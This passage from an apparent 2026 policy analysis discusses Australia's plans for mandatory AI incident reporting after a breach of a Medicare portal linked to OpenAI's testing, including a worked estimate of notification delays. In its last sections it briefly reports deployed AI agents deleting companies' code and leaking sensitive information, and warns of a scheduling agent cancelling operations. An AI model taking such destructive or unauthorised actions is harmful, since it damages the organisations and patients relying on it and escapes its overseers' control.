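On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and promised mandatory reporting and a regulator that could impose penalties. The recommendation on reporting only asked the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which also notes that the government did not release the review's findings. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points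 out that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. Legislation is due in 2027. The parliamentary committee on AI had a deadline of 30 November, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

How much a reporting deadline would help depends on when the clock starts. Suppose the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from the day it recorded the breach:

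detection + notification = 54 + 3 = 57 days

Services Australia would have heard 26 days sooner, cutting its 83-day wait by a little under a third. The 54 days before discovery would remain, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. A deadline that starts at discovery may also discourage companies from searching their logs, since each discovery creates a legal duty. To shorten the time before discovery, a law would also have to require monitoring. If OpenAI had spotted the breach within a week and reported it three days later, the wait would have been 10 days.

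The law should also name a recipient who is on duty at all hours. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that national standards due by the end of 2026 would set a method for reporting incidents, although the reporting period is still unclear. Companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties. That would give them a reason to look for incidents, provided that an early report doesn't excuse carelessness in running the test. Criminal law did little in this case. The federal police told the inquiry that they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

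The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, lists California, New York and the EU as jurisdictions that require AI incident reporting, though New York's law takes effect only on 1 January 2027. It adds that "reporting is not response", and the Medicare timeline supports this. The portal stayed open for five and a half days after OpenAI's email arrived. The delay would have mattered much more if someone had been using the weakness to steal patient records.

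### A persistent feature?

Jackson, who wrote before most of these incidents became public, argues that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life that countries have to manage. He thinks a country should judge its success with AI by the benefits minus the damage from accidents and misuse. Most of the incidents he has in mind fall far short of a national catastrophe, but a thousand failures costing $2 million each cost as much as one $2 billion disaster, and none of them would meet the threshold for a crisis. On this view, a country that adopts AI later but manages the damage better could eventually overtake an early adopter.

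The number of organisations that OpenAI has notified fits Jackson's prediction. The four best-known cases fit it less well, because they all happened during developers' own testing or training, and he is mainly concerned with agents used by businesses and governments. Developers could prevent many breaches like those of 2026 by isolating their tests properly, but that would not stop a hospital's scheduling agent from cancelling the wrong operations. Jackson does cite early failures of agents already in use, including agents that deleted companies' code and leaked sensitive information. He also cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which only one in five firms already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

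Incident records should therefore separate breaches that begin in a developer's tests from failures of deployed agents. If the first kind becomes rare in 2027 while the second keeps increasing, that would support Jackson's view of which problem will last. The comparison will be informative only if developers keep searching their logs as thoroughly as OpenAI did this autumn.
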